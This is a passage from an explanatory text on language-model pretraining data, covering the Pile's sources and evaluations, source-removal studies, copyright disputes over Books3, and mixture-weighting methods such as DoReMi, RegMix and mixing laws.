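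Pre-training on the uncleaned pages gave the lowest score on every test the team ran except SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, where Wikipedia alone scored 0.03 points lower.

Wikipedia and books together beat C4 by 1.88 points on SuperGLUE, but almost all of this gain came from MultiRC, one of the benchmark's eight tasks. MultiRC is a reading test that takes more of its passages from fiction than from any other source. Its exact-match score rose from 25.78 with C4 to 50.93 with Wikipedia and books. That score makes up half of the MultiRC result, or a sixteenth of the SuperGLUE average, so the rise added about 1.6 points to the average.

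News pages had a similar effect on ReCoRD, a reading test about news articles, where exact matches rose from 68.16 to 73.72. The score on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, rose by 1.2 points with Wikipedia and books but by only 0.4 points with Wikipedia alone, little more than the standard deviation.

Raffel and colleagues conclude that pre-training on text similar to a task can improve performance on it. They call this unsurprising but unsatisfying, because they wanted a model that could adapt to any kind of task.

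Selected sources also run out quickly. When the team applied the Reddit filter to C4, only about 2 GB remained, so they filtered 12 months of crawls instead and got 17 GB. This was enough for a run of 34 billion tokens, which is only about eight times the size of the smallest corpus. A run of a trillion tokens would repeat the smallest corpus more than 200 times.

### What the Pile contains

Combining many sources can give a corpus both variety and size. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe an 825 GiB corpus that the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources. They hoped that a model trained on varied text would cope better with unfamiliar subjects. About 97% of the text is English.

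| Source | Size | Passes | Share of training text | Average document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (pages from Common Crawl) | 227 GiB | 1 | 18.1% | 4.3 KiB |
| PubMed Central (biomedical papers) | 90 GiB | 2 | 14.4% | 31 KiB |
| Books3 | 101 GiB | 1.5 | 12.1% | 538 KiB |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked on Reddit) | 63 GiB | 2 | 10.0% | 3.9 KiB |
| arXiv (papers in physics, mathematics and computing) | 56 GiB | 2 | 9.0% | 47 KiB |
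| GitHub (program code) | 95 GiB | 1 | 7.6% | 5.3 KiB |
| FreeLaw (US court opinions) | 51 GiB | 1.5 | 6.1% | 15 KiB |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 32 GiB | 2 | 5.1% | 2.2 KiB |
| English Wikipedia | 6.4 GiB | 3 | 1.5% | 1.1 KiB |
| 13 others | 103 GiB | 1.5–2.5 | 16.1% | |

The other 13 sources include patents, film subtitles, older books, chat logs and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron.

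During one full epoch over the Pile, a model reads some sources more than once, which raises the total from 825 to 1,254 GiB. It reads Wikipedia three times, for 19.1 GiB, so Wikipedia's share rises from 0.8% of the stored text to 1.5% of what the model reads. The share of Common Crawl pages falls from more than a quarter to 18%. Gao and colleagues chose the number of passes by hand to favour sources they considered better, whereas some later teams have calculated the weights automatically.

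### How well the first models did

To test the Pile, Gao and colleagues trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on 40 GB of text. One used the Pile, one used CC-100, and one used English text from Common Crawl's WET files with no further cleaning. Before training, they removed text that overlapped with the tests.

| Test | The Pile | CC-100 | Raw crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText, perplexity | 5.59 | 8.27 | 11.75 |
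| LAMBADA, perplexity | 12.78 | 11.78 | 19.84 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 50.1% | 49.7% | 43.8% |
| The Pile's held-out text, bits per byte | 0.943 | 1.329 | 1.128 |

WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, so the Pile's three passes over Wikipedia probably account for part of its large lead on that benchmark. In LAMBADA, a model has to guess the last word of a passage from a novel. Books make up about 15% of the Pile's training text, but the model trained on the Pile was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the one trained on CC-100, and its perplexity was worse.

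The last row favours the Pile because the held-out text comes from the same 22 sources as the Pile's training text. A model trained on court opinions will predict them better than one trained on few of them. The results for single sources show how large this effect is.

| Held-out text, bits per byte | The Pile | CC-100 | Raw crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.029 |
| Books3 | 1.073 | 1.226 | 1.137 |
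| Wikipedia | 0.896 | 1.181 | 1.025 |
| PubMed Central | 0.633 | 1.131 | 0.912 |
| GitHub | 0.560 | 1.651 | 0.930 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.521 | 3.177 | 2.623 |

The model trained on the Pile outperforms the one trained on raw crawl by the most on mathematics, code and research papers, and by the least on ordinary web pages. The small lead on web pages is still notable, since less than a third of the Pile's training text came from the general web. But the same extractor processed both the held-out pages and the Pile's web pages, which gave the Pile model a slight advantage.

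Surprisingly, the model trained on raw crawl data did better than the one trained on CC-100 on 21 of the 22 sources, all except film subtitles. Gao and colleagues suspect that CC-100's perplexity filter caused the gap. They describe it as discarding pages that are too different from Wikipedia or too similar to it. Pages with code or formulas are likely to fail such a test, and the CC-100 model was far worse at predicting code. The team did not check this explanation by training on the same crawl with and without the filter.

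CC-100 did much better than raw crawl on WikiText but much worse on the Pile's Wikipedia text. A likely reason is that WikiText contains only articles that Wikipedia's editors have marked as good, while the Pile also includes ordinary ones, many of them short or full of lists. A filter that favours polished prose would help with the good articles but could hurt with the ordinary ones.

### What GPT-3's training text lacked

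OpenAI trained GPT-3 mostly on web pages and books, and Gao and colleagues used the Pile to look for subjects it had missed. GPT-3's error on each source is not enough to find them, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. They therefore compared GPT-3 with their own Pile-trained model, using OpenWebText2 as the reference:

$$\Delta = \left(E^{\text{GPT-3}}_{\text{source}} - E^{\text{GPT-3}}_{\text{web}}\right) - \left(E^{\text{Pile}}_{\text{source}} - E^{\text{Pile}}_{\text{web}}\right)$$

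The largest GPT-3 model had an error of 0.770 bits per byte on arXiv papers and 0.624 on the reference pages, so its error was 0.146 higher on the papers. The Pile-trained model's error was 0.199 lower on the papers (0.795 against 0.994). These two differences are 0.345 apart, which suggests that GPT-3 was trained on too few such papers.

The same calculation gives about 0.87 for mathematics problems, 0.39 for biomedical papers, 0.37 for code and 0.27 for court opinions. It gives only 0.07 for Wikipedia and practically zero for Books3, which fits with GPT-3's training on Wikipedia and books. The measure is rough, because GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as the other model, and size may help more with some kinds of text than with others.

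### Removing one source at a time

A model that predicts research papers better does not necessarily answer questions better. Longpre and colleagues tested this by dividing a deduplicated version of the Pile into nine groups and training a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model with each group left out. They fine-tuned every model on the same set of questions and compared it with a model trained on all the groups. The table gives the change in points on 27 question-answering datasets, with separate columns for three subjects.

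| Group removed | Share of text | All questions | Books | Academic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −2.9 | −5.9 | −8.0 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | +1.0 | −1.6 | −6.5 |
| OpenWebText2 | 7% | −1.4 | +0.1 | +0.6 | −5.8 |
| PubMed | 15% | −1.2 | +3.9 | −1.5 | −5.9 |
| Legal | 9% | −0.6 | +3.8 | +0.8 | −2.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | +3.0 | +0.9 | −4.4 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | +2.9 | +1.2 | −5.8 |
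| Academic | 13% | +0.2 | +0.3 | +2.2 | −1.1 |
| Social | 1% | +0.4 | +2.6 | +3.5 | −3.5 |

Many of these differences could be chance, since Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each row. Removing the social group, about 1% of the text, raised the academic score by 3.5 points and lowered the common-sense score by the same amount. It is hard to see why so little text would have such large and opposite effects. All nine removals lowered the common-sense score, which could mean that every group helps or that the one model trained on everything happened to do well.

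The averages over all 27 datasets should be steadier, but the results for the last five groups, between −0.6 and +0.4, are too close together to rank. The losses from removing Common Crawl and books are large enough to take seriously, but the losses from removing OpenWebText2 and PubMed are less certain.

The groups also differ greatly in size, and Longpre and colleagues kept them that way because web pages are plentiful and Wikipedia is not. For each percentage point of text removed, the average fell by about 0.39 points for books, 0.20 for OpenWebText2, 0.18 for Common Crawl and 0.14 for Wikipedia. This makes books look the most valuable, though a model may well learn more from the first gigabyte of a source than from the last. Size alone does not explain the losses, because removing code and mathematics, almost a fifth of the text, barely changed the average on questions that did not require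 programming.

Removing one source from a mixture measures what it adds to the others, not how useful it is alone. If a fact is in Wikipedia and on ten web pages, a model trained without Wikipedia can still learn it. Removing Wikipedia lowered scores on Wikipedia questions by 1.3 points, compared with 3.2 for removing Common Crawl. But the rest of the Pile could not fully replace PubMed. Removing it lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8 points, more than any other removal.

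Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers include as many sources as possible and collect more books and varied web text. But the models trained without books or OpenWebText2 wrote less toxic text, though they were slightly worse at recognizing it.

### The case for web text alone

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* presents evidence that web text doesn't need curated sources added to it. RefinedWeb's developers removed Wikipedia, arXiv and other common curated sources from their crawl because they expected users to add them separately. Models trained on this web text alone still scored higher on average over six tasks than models trained on the Pile.

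| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb before filtering and deduplication | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% |

The Pile was only slightly better than the unfiltered pages, and C4 beat it at both model sizes. RefinedWeb's developers then trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of their dataset. These performed as well as GPT-3 models and better than public models trained on the Pile. To rule out differences in training method, the developers also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the Pile, and it too did worse than the RefinedWeb model.

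The six tasks in the table cover plausible continuations, pronouns, practical knowledge, reading and school science. None covers programming, law or medicine, although about half of the Pile's text is papers, patents, court opinions, code and other mostly technical material. The Pile was therefore at a disadvantage in this comparison, just as the web corpora were when Gao and colleagues tested them on the Pile's own sources.

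Poor cleaning also explains part of the Pile's deficit. Applying RefinedWeb's filters and deduplication to the Pile raised the smaller model's score from 53.4% to 55.2%, closing almost two-thirds of the gap with RefinedWeb. But it also removed 66% of the text and must have changed the balance of sources.

DCLM tested how adding curated text to web corpora of different quality affects model performance. It compared 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on web text alone with models trained on a mixture of 67% web text and 33% Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub. Meta had used similar proportions for its first LLaMA model. Each model's score is its average over DCLM's 22 core tasks.

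| Web corpus | Alone | With curated sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama's web pages | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

Curated sources helped less when the web text was better, and with DCLM they lowered the score by 1.2 points. That loss is about three times the standard deviation between repeated runs of a smaller model, so it is probably real. Because a training run has a fixed length, curated text takes the place of web text, and adding it helps only if it is more useful for the tests than the text it replaces. The choice of web text mattered more than the additions. Moving from C4 to DCLM raised the score by 7.4 points, compared with 2.2 for adding curated sources to C4.

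DCLM's builders still added a corpus of code and one of mathematical writing to their web text when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for general use. They acknowledge that models trained on DCLM do less well on code and mathematics than on language understanding.

### Curation inside the classifier

A good filter can replace some curated text, but people still have to decide what counts as good text. For the Pile, they chose 22 sources. For DCLM, they chose about 200,000 positive examples to train a classifier, which then filtered trillions of tokens. The choice of examples mattered, since positive examples from Wikipedia had produced a much worse corpus.

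RefinedWeb is better evidence that web text can do without curation, because its developers used no quality classifier. But RefinedWeb still gained 1.4 points when DCLM's builders added curated sources. Of the datasets in that experiment, only DCLM did better without them. Filtering with a trained classifier does not guarantee that result. RedPajama's builders had also filtered their web pages with one, trained to recognize pages that Wikipedia cites, and those pages still gained 1.7 points from the curated sources.

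A classifier can search the whole crawl and find a clear explanation on an obscure site that nobody would think to add as a source. But it cannot select a book or code repository that the crawler never saved, or restore formulas that the extractor destroyed. A corpus builder usually knows the publisher and licence of sources collected one by one, but often knows only the web address of a page that a classifier picked from billions.

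### What each source seems to supply

Books are much longer than web pages. The average Books3 document is 538 KiB, or roughly 160,000 tokens at the Pile's average of 3.4 bytes per token, while the average Pile-CC page is 4.3 KiB, or roughly 1,300 tokens. Gao and colleagues included books so that models could learn to use distant context and tell coherent stories. Their tests could hardly have shown such a benefit, because GPT-3-style models process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so an average book would have been split into about 80 pieces.

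Books also contain a different kind of storytelling from encyclopaedias. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) used small classifiers to rate about 13 million passages from the Dolma corpus for features such as conflict and how far the reader sees events through a character's eyes. Reddit posts and books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright works, scored high on both but lower on references to particular times, while Wikipedia showed the opposite pattern.

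Adding more Reddit posts is not a reliable way to add storytelling to a corpus, however. Johnson and colleagues found that documents from the same source varied almost as much as documents in the whole sample. The standard deviation within a source was, on average, 0.96 times that of the whole sample, and Reddit posts varied even more than the whole sample. The researchers did not train language models on different mixtures, so it is unknown whether training on more narrative text makes a model write better stories.

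Wikipedia may be especially useful for teaching models to recognize names of people, places and organizations, though the evidence is weak. *PashtoCorp* (Rahman, 2026) presents a 1.25-billion-word corpus of Pashto. Rahman continued training an existing multilingual model on versions of the corpus that each lacked one group of sources, then fine-tuned it to recognize names. Without Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.7% of the documents, the model's $F_1$ score was 10.3%, compared with 19.6% for the full corpus.

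That result comes from a single run with 100 training sentences, and the full-corpus model had trained for almost twice as many steps. Without any training on the new corpus, the model averaged 19.0% in one set of runs and 13.0% in another, so 10.3% could be bad luck. The test also uses sentences from Wikipedia, so this is another case of matching the training text to the test.

Rahman also found that books and reports in PDF format made up 0.6% of the documents but supplied 2.2 million distinct words, 35% of the corpus's total. Some of these words are probably conversion errors, since a much larger collection of radio news added only 55,000. Removing the web crawl raised perplexity more than removing any other group. Small sources may therefore add rare words and names, while web pages supply most of the ordinary language.

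The clearest recent result, on mathematics, comes from Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *MixtureVitae*, describes a 211-billion-token corpus of web pages, papers, code and a large collection of instructions and worked problems, much of it machine-written. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the full mixture and on versions without one of its main parts, using 100 billion tokens for each model.

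| Training text | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 47% | 34% |
| Without web pages | 41% | 33% |
| Without instructions and mathematics | 3% | 14% |

Almost all of the model's ability to solve school mathematics problems depended on the instructions and worked problems. But that part of the corpus includes GSM8K's training questions and many others in the same style. The result therefore resembles the jump on MultiRC when T5 trained on fiction, and is weaker evidence about reasoning in general. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the result, since the scores for the full corpus stayed about as high when the researchers excluded overlapping test items.

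Removing the web pages also lowered the average score on ten general tests, though by less than removing the instructions did. Web text can thus help the same model a lot on one kind of task and very little on another. A single average over tests hides this difference, which is one reason why the results of studies of books and Wikipedia seem to conflict.

### Why Books3 left open corpora

Books3 came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, and contained about 197,000 books. Most were modern works, unlike the pre-1919 books that the Pile took from Project Gutenberg. Gao and colleagues documented the origin of Books3, but they had no licences from the books' authors or publishers.

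In August 2023, the website that hosted Books3 took it down after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish group that represents publishers and other copyright holders. Hugging Face later disabled access to its version, citing reports of copyright infringement. Anyone reproducing a model trained on the original Pile must now either omit Books3, one of the Pile's largest sources, or use an unauthorized copy.

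In June 2025, two US judges considered whether using such books was fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training language models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded Books3 along with millions of other pirated books. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

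In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had not produced enough evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that authors with better evidence could win. Other courts do not have to follow either ruling. Under the Anthropic ruling, though, how a corpus builder obtains a book matters as much as the training. A company can buy and scan books for its own models, but this does not permit it to publish the text in an open corpus.

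### Openly licensed replacements

Several teams have tried to build corpora from text that anyone may share. The Common Pile, a successor to the Pile in aim and name, collects public-domain and openly licensed text, and Comma-0.1 is the training mixture made from it. Common Corpus is a similar collection. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two collections with their own corpus and with ordinary web corpora by training the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens from each.

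| Corpus | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 53% | 32% | 38% |
| Comma-0.1 | 6% | 13% | 22% |
| Common Corpus | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| C4 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DCLM | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Comma-0.1 scored far higher on programming than the web corpora, probably because the Common Pile includes openly licensed code. The web corpora scored close to zero even though two of them were made with some of the best filters available, so better filtering has not given these models the programming ability that a modest amount of code can provide.

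The order was different on the average of ten general tests, where DCLM and the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC came first and MixtureVitae was well ahead of the other licensed corpora. By the end of training, MixtureVitae had almost caught up with DCLM. It was strongest on exam and science questions. On four tests of everyday knowledge and plausible continuations, including HellaSwag and PIQA, it only equalled Comma-0.1, and both trailed the web corpora. One likely reason is that recipes, personal stories and household advice seldom come with an open licence.

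MixtureVitae's legal position is also less simple than if it used only explicitly licensed text. The corpus includes government websites without a clear licence because its builders argue that such text exists for public use. They also searched web pages for phrases such as "CC-BY-SA", the name of an open licence, and excluded pages with phrases such as "all rights reserved". This search could wrongly accept the garden shop's whole page about ferns if the page credits a photograph under that licence, even though the shop never licensed its text.

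Nguyen and colleagues used only models with permissive licences to produce the machine-written part, but such a licence covers the model and not the text its developers trained it on. A model trained on copyrighted books can have a permissive licence, and its output may pass some of what it learned from those books into a corpus that contains none of them.

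## Choosing the proportions of a mixture

A developer who combines web pages with code, mathematics and books must decide what share of the training tokens each source will supply. The run has a fixed length, so more of one source means less of another. If $w_i$ is the mixture weight of source $i$, the aim is usually to solve

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_j v_j\,L_j(w),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

where $L_j(w)$ is the loss on test text $j$ after training with weights $w$, and $v_j$ is the importance the developer gives that text. Some developers use benchmark scores instead of loss. Either way, an exact value for one mixture takes a full training run, so nobody can try more than a few at full size.

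Sources also differ in size. If source $i$ has $n_i$ distinct tokens and the run has $T$ tokens, the model reads the source

$$e_i=\frac{w_i\,T}{n_i}$$

times. The same weight can mean a fraction of one pass over a large source and dozens of passes over a small one.

### Weights set by hand

OpenAI gave Wikipedia extra weight in GPT-3's training text because it considered Wikipedia high-quality, and EleutherAI likewise used its judgment of quality to choose the number of passes over each of the Pile's sources. Google tuned the mixture weights for GLaM and PaLM on downstream tasks. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) warn in *DoReMi* that such tuning can take thousands of training runs and may fit the weights too closely to the chosen tasks.

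### DoReMi: two small models

DoReMi, which researchers at Google DeepMind and Stanford developed, needs only two small training runs and no downstream tasks. The first run trains a reference model on a starting mixture, which shows how well a model of that size can learn each source. The second trains a proxy model of the same size while a program adjusts the weights. At each step, the program calculates the proxy's excess loss on each source, meaning its loss minus the reference model's. The weights and the proxy then pull in opposite directions:

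$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\left[\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i^{\text{ref}}\right]$$

The program shifts weight towards the sources where the proxy's excess loss is highest, while the proxy, with parameters $\theta$, is trained to reduce that loss. At each update, the program multiplies each source's weight by $e^{\lambda_i}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the source's excess loss, and rescales the weights to add up to one. If two sources start at 50% and have excess losses of 0.2 and 0.1, their weights become 52.5% and 47.5%. The average weights over the whole run become the mixture for the large model.

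Plain loss would not work as well as excess loss, because some text is hard to predict however long a model trains. The reference model also predicts such text badly, so the text's excess loss stays low. The gains were smaller when Xie and colleagues used either model's loss alone.

With small models of 280 million parameters, DoReMi moved most of the Pile's weight to web pages.

| Source | Starting weight | DoReMi's weight |
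|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| OpenWebText2 | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Books3 | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| arXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% |

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the new weights scored an average of 6.5 points higher than the baseline on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks. It matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The two small runs used 8% as much computing power as the large one.

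The large model also predicted all 22 sources better, even arXiv, which had lost 97% of its weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable sources need few examples, which frees tokens for text that helps with everything else. However, the baseline may have been weak. It gives Wikipedia a weight of 9.2%, but Wikipedia supplies only 1.5% of the text in an epoch of the Pile. The researchers say that shares vary with the tokenizer, but that can hardly explain a sixfold difference.

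The weights also depend on the size of the small models. When these had 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, DoReMi gave more weight to OpenWebText2 than to Pile-CC, and the large model's average loss fell by 0.10 instead of 0.24. The 1-billion-parameter proxy had trained badly and predicted every source worse than an ordinary model of the same size.

### RegMix: hundreds of tiny models

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced the two small models with 512 tiny ones. Each had 1 million parameters and trained on 1 billion tokens with a different random mixture of 17 sources from the Pile. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss on Pile-CC from the 17 weights of its mixture. They used it to evaluate many new mixtures, which takes under ten seconds per million, and averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss.

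The method assumes that mixtures rank in the same order at any model size and training length. To test this, the researchers trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Increasing the number of tiny models helped more than training each one for longer. A regression on 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each outperformed one on 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

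They then compared RegMix with other ways of setting the weights, again with 1-billion-parameter models.

| Mixture | Average of 14 tests | Operations used to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile's hand-set weights | 45.1 | none |
| DoReMi's weights | 46.8 | $3.7\times10^{19}$ |
| Pile-CC alone | 46.8 | none |
| RegMix | 47.3 | $3.5\times10^{18}$ |

DoReMi's weights again beat the hand-set ones, but by only 1.7 points, and they did no better than training on web pages alone. Liu and colleagues rescaled the published weights to the 17 sources, which may have put DoReMi at a disadvantage. RegMix's lead over web pages alone is also small, at 0.5 points, and about two-thirds of it comes from one test, COPA. None of the 14 tests covers programming or mathematics, where sources other than web pages would matter more.

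### Mixing laws

A mixing law is a formula that predicts loss from the weights. Ye and colleagues proposed the best-known one in 2024. As *BiMix* (2024) presents it, the loss on text $i$ with $m$ sources is

$$L_i(w)=c_i+k_i\exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m}t_{ij}\,w_j\right)$$

Here $c_i$ and $k_i$ set the general level of the loss, and $t_{ij}$ measures how source $j$ affects the loss on text $i$. A negative value means the source lowers the loss. Suppose that for program code $c$ is 2.0, $k$ is 1.5, and only the code source has an effect, with $t=-5$. Raising its weight from 10% to 20% lowers the loss from 2.91 to 2.55. A similar further drop, to 2.20, requires raising the weight to 40%.

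A developer estimates the constants from small runs and solves for the best weights. Each test text needs $m+2$ constants, so 22 sources and 22 test texts need 528. *BiMix* reduces the number by predicting a source's loss from its own weight and the number of training steps. These predictions may be inaccurate for many sources. In Liu and colleagues' 512 runs, a source's own weight predicted its loss well for mathematics problems but poorly for most other sources, including web pages.

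The formula above also holds only for one model size and training length. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) gives two versions of a law that includes both as inputs. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) notes that the simpler version implies that the ranking of mixtures hardly changes with scale. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) gives another law that accounts for model size. In models with up to 55 billion parameters, its mixtures gave higher benchmark accuracy than those from competing methods, with less computing power.

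It is hard to tell which method is best, because nearly every team reports that its own works best. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports lower perplexity for its model than for RegMix, BiMix and two other laws. *Chameleon* (2025) reports better results than Ye and colleagues' weights with about a hundredth of the compute. But Ye's team had tuned those weights for the Pile, and the *Chameleon* test used SlimPajama. Even there, Ye's weights gave lower perplexity than *Chameleon*'s on arXiv and GitHub.

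*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that no existing method consistently beat sampling equally from every source, and that some did worse by up to 6.9 points of perplexity. The methods' formulas could usually fit the results, but the methods estimated the constants in them inaccurately. The paper's own method re-estimates these constants throughout training.

### Dividing web text by topic and format

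All these methods assign weights to sources, but "web pages" is a very broad source. *Organize the Web* (2025) presents WebOrganizer, a pair of classifiers that label each page by topic and by format. The garden shop's page about ferns might be labeled as gardening by topic and as a how-to guide by format. A developer can then weight each category as if it were a separate source.

WebOrganizer labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens and improved downstream scores by changing the balance of categories. According to Johnson and colleagues, its weights came from RegMix, with MMLU and HellaSwag as targets, so the result partly reflects what those two tests measure. Each page gets only one topic, even if it covers several. "Science and technology" is a single category, which is too broad for a developer who wants more chemistry but not more astronomy.

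Olmo 3's developers set a weight for each of WebOrganizer's 24 topics within their web text and scientific PDFs, and for each programming language. They chose the weights with a method similar to RegMix, using models of 30 million parameters. Chen, Lo and colleagues (2026), who developed the method, recommend in *Olmix* using about three small models per category, or roughly 72 for 24 topics.

New data often arrives while a team is still choosing weights. Olmo 3's PDFs, for example, were ready much later than its other sources, so the team worked in three rounds. In each round, it froze the proportions it had already found, treated them as a single source, and searched only for the new weights. This took far fewer runs than starting again, but as *Olmo 3* explains, it restricts the search to part of the possible mixtures.

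### Why short trials mislead about small sources

Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of excellent text, and a weight of 10% looks best in a trial run of 1 billion tokens. The model trains on the whole source once in that trial. In the full run of 100 billion tokens, the same weight means 10 billion tokens, so the model trains on the source 100 times. By then another pass barely improves the model, and a weight of 10% is much too high.

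Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Repetition Mismatch* that this is a main reason mixtures chosen in small experiments fail at full size. They propose shrinking the source along with the run. In the example, the developer would use only 1 million tokens of the excellent text in the trial, so that a 10% weight again means 100 passes.

They tested this by mixing FineWeb with either 117 million tokens of WikiText or 120 million tokens of medical abstracts from PubMed. They trained models of five sizes and varied the mixture in steps of 5 percentage points until they found the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the small source. The full runs used about 3.8 billion tokens, and the shortest trials used a sixteenth of that. For the largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of WikiText was as follows:

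| Tokens in the run | Best share, ordinary trial | Best share, repeats matched |
|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 15% | 15% |

The shortest ordinary trial missed the right share of WikiText by 85 percentage points, compared with 10 for the matched trial. For PubMed, the errors were 70 and 15 points. A full run using the ordinary trial's WikiText share would have made 32 passes over WikiText and included no web pages, while the best full run made about five passes.

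A developer can also run ordinary trials of several lengths and extrapolate from the results. Two such trials came within 9 points for the largest model with WikiText, about as close as one matched trial, but they used 19% of the full run's tokens instead of 6%. Three or four ordinary trials were more accurate than any number of matched ones, but used 44% and 94% of the tokens, respectively. These percentages count one model at each length, but a trial needs a model for every candidate mixture, so testing ten mixtures at 6% each uses more than half as many tokens as the full run.

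For a mixture of WikiText, PubMed and FineWeb, one matched trial gave an estimate of 85% web text for a model with 757 million parameters, but the best share was 65%. Adding a second matched trial gave the correct share.

The remedy failed for the smallest model, which has 30 million parameters. Its error with WikiText was 55 points, compared with 25 for the ordinary trial. In a full run, this model did best with about 24 passes over WikiText, so the shrunken WikiText in the trial contained too little distinct text for the model to learn from.

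This affects methods that use very small models, because Zhou and colleagues used the same model size in the trials and the full run. If a tiny model benefits from 24 passes and a large one from five, trials with the tiny model may favor too much repetition even when the number of passes matches. RegMix's trials are also 25 times shorter than the runs they guide. DoReMi's small models train for as many steps as the large one, but its proxy model draws equally from every source and so repeats the small sources too often.

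The error is probably smaller for a general-purpose model than in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues tested only on text like the small source, which is why 100% WikiText could come out best in a short trial. A developer who also tested on web pages would be unlikely to get that result. Zhou and colleagues also trained most models only once, although the loss changed by less than 0.01 when they repeated runs for ten settings.

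### What recent open models use

Recent open models get most of their training text from the web. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) lists the mixtures from the first and longest stage of training for Olmo 3, Marin (an openly developed model) and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. The figures for Meta's MobileLLM-R2 come from Zhao and colleagues, with the model's many small sources sorted into the same groups.

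| Model | General web | Code | Mathematics | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | 92.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% | – |
| SmolLM3 | 79.8% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| Olmo 3 | 76.9% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 12.6%, academic PDFs |
| MobileLLM-R2 | 59.2% | about 3.5% | about 4.6% | about 33%, half of it synthetic |

The Pile, by comparison, took 18% of its training text from Common Crawl and another 10% from pages linked on Reddit. The change fits what DoReMi and RegMix found, but web text has also improved a great deal since 2020.

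Meta's team initially chose its weights without training small models. A program counted the word sequences that samples from 194 sources shared with text representing the target abilities. It accepted the closest matches more often, and each source's weight was its share of the accepted samples. The team then trained models on 50 billion tokens from each candidate mixture and compared their benchmark scores. It allowed no source more than four epochs, which limits the damage from repetition even if that damage doesn't show up in a trial.

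When changing the weights did not fix a weak ability, the team had a language model write new text that connects two subjects, such as explanations of code in ordinary prose. This synthetic text makes up 15.8% of the mixture and raised the average score on 19 benchmarks by 1.27 points.

### Changing the mixture late in training

Developers often finish pre-training with one or more shorter stages with less web text and more of the sources they value most. Zhao and colleagues used two such stages of 105 billion tokens each, after a first stage of 1.2 trillion.

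| Source | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web | 59% | 37% | 7% |
| Code | about 3.5% | 28% | 39% |
| Mathematics | about 4.6% | 15% | 49% |

A small source can dominate a short training stage without being repeated many times. The third stage includes about 51 billion tokens of mathematics, which would have made up only 4% of the first stage.

Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, tried several such schedules but kept one mixture throughout because the schedules barely affected results after fine-tuning. Their models are encoders, which read a whole text at once and are useful for classifying or searching documents rather than writing them. The researchers suggest that a late change in the mixture mainly alters which words a model tends to predict. This can raise the model's scores without fine-tuning, but matters little once the model has been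 fine-tuned on labelled examples for a task.

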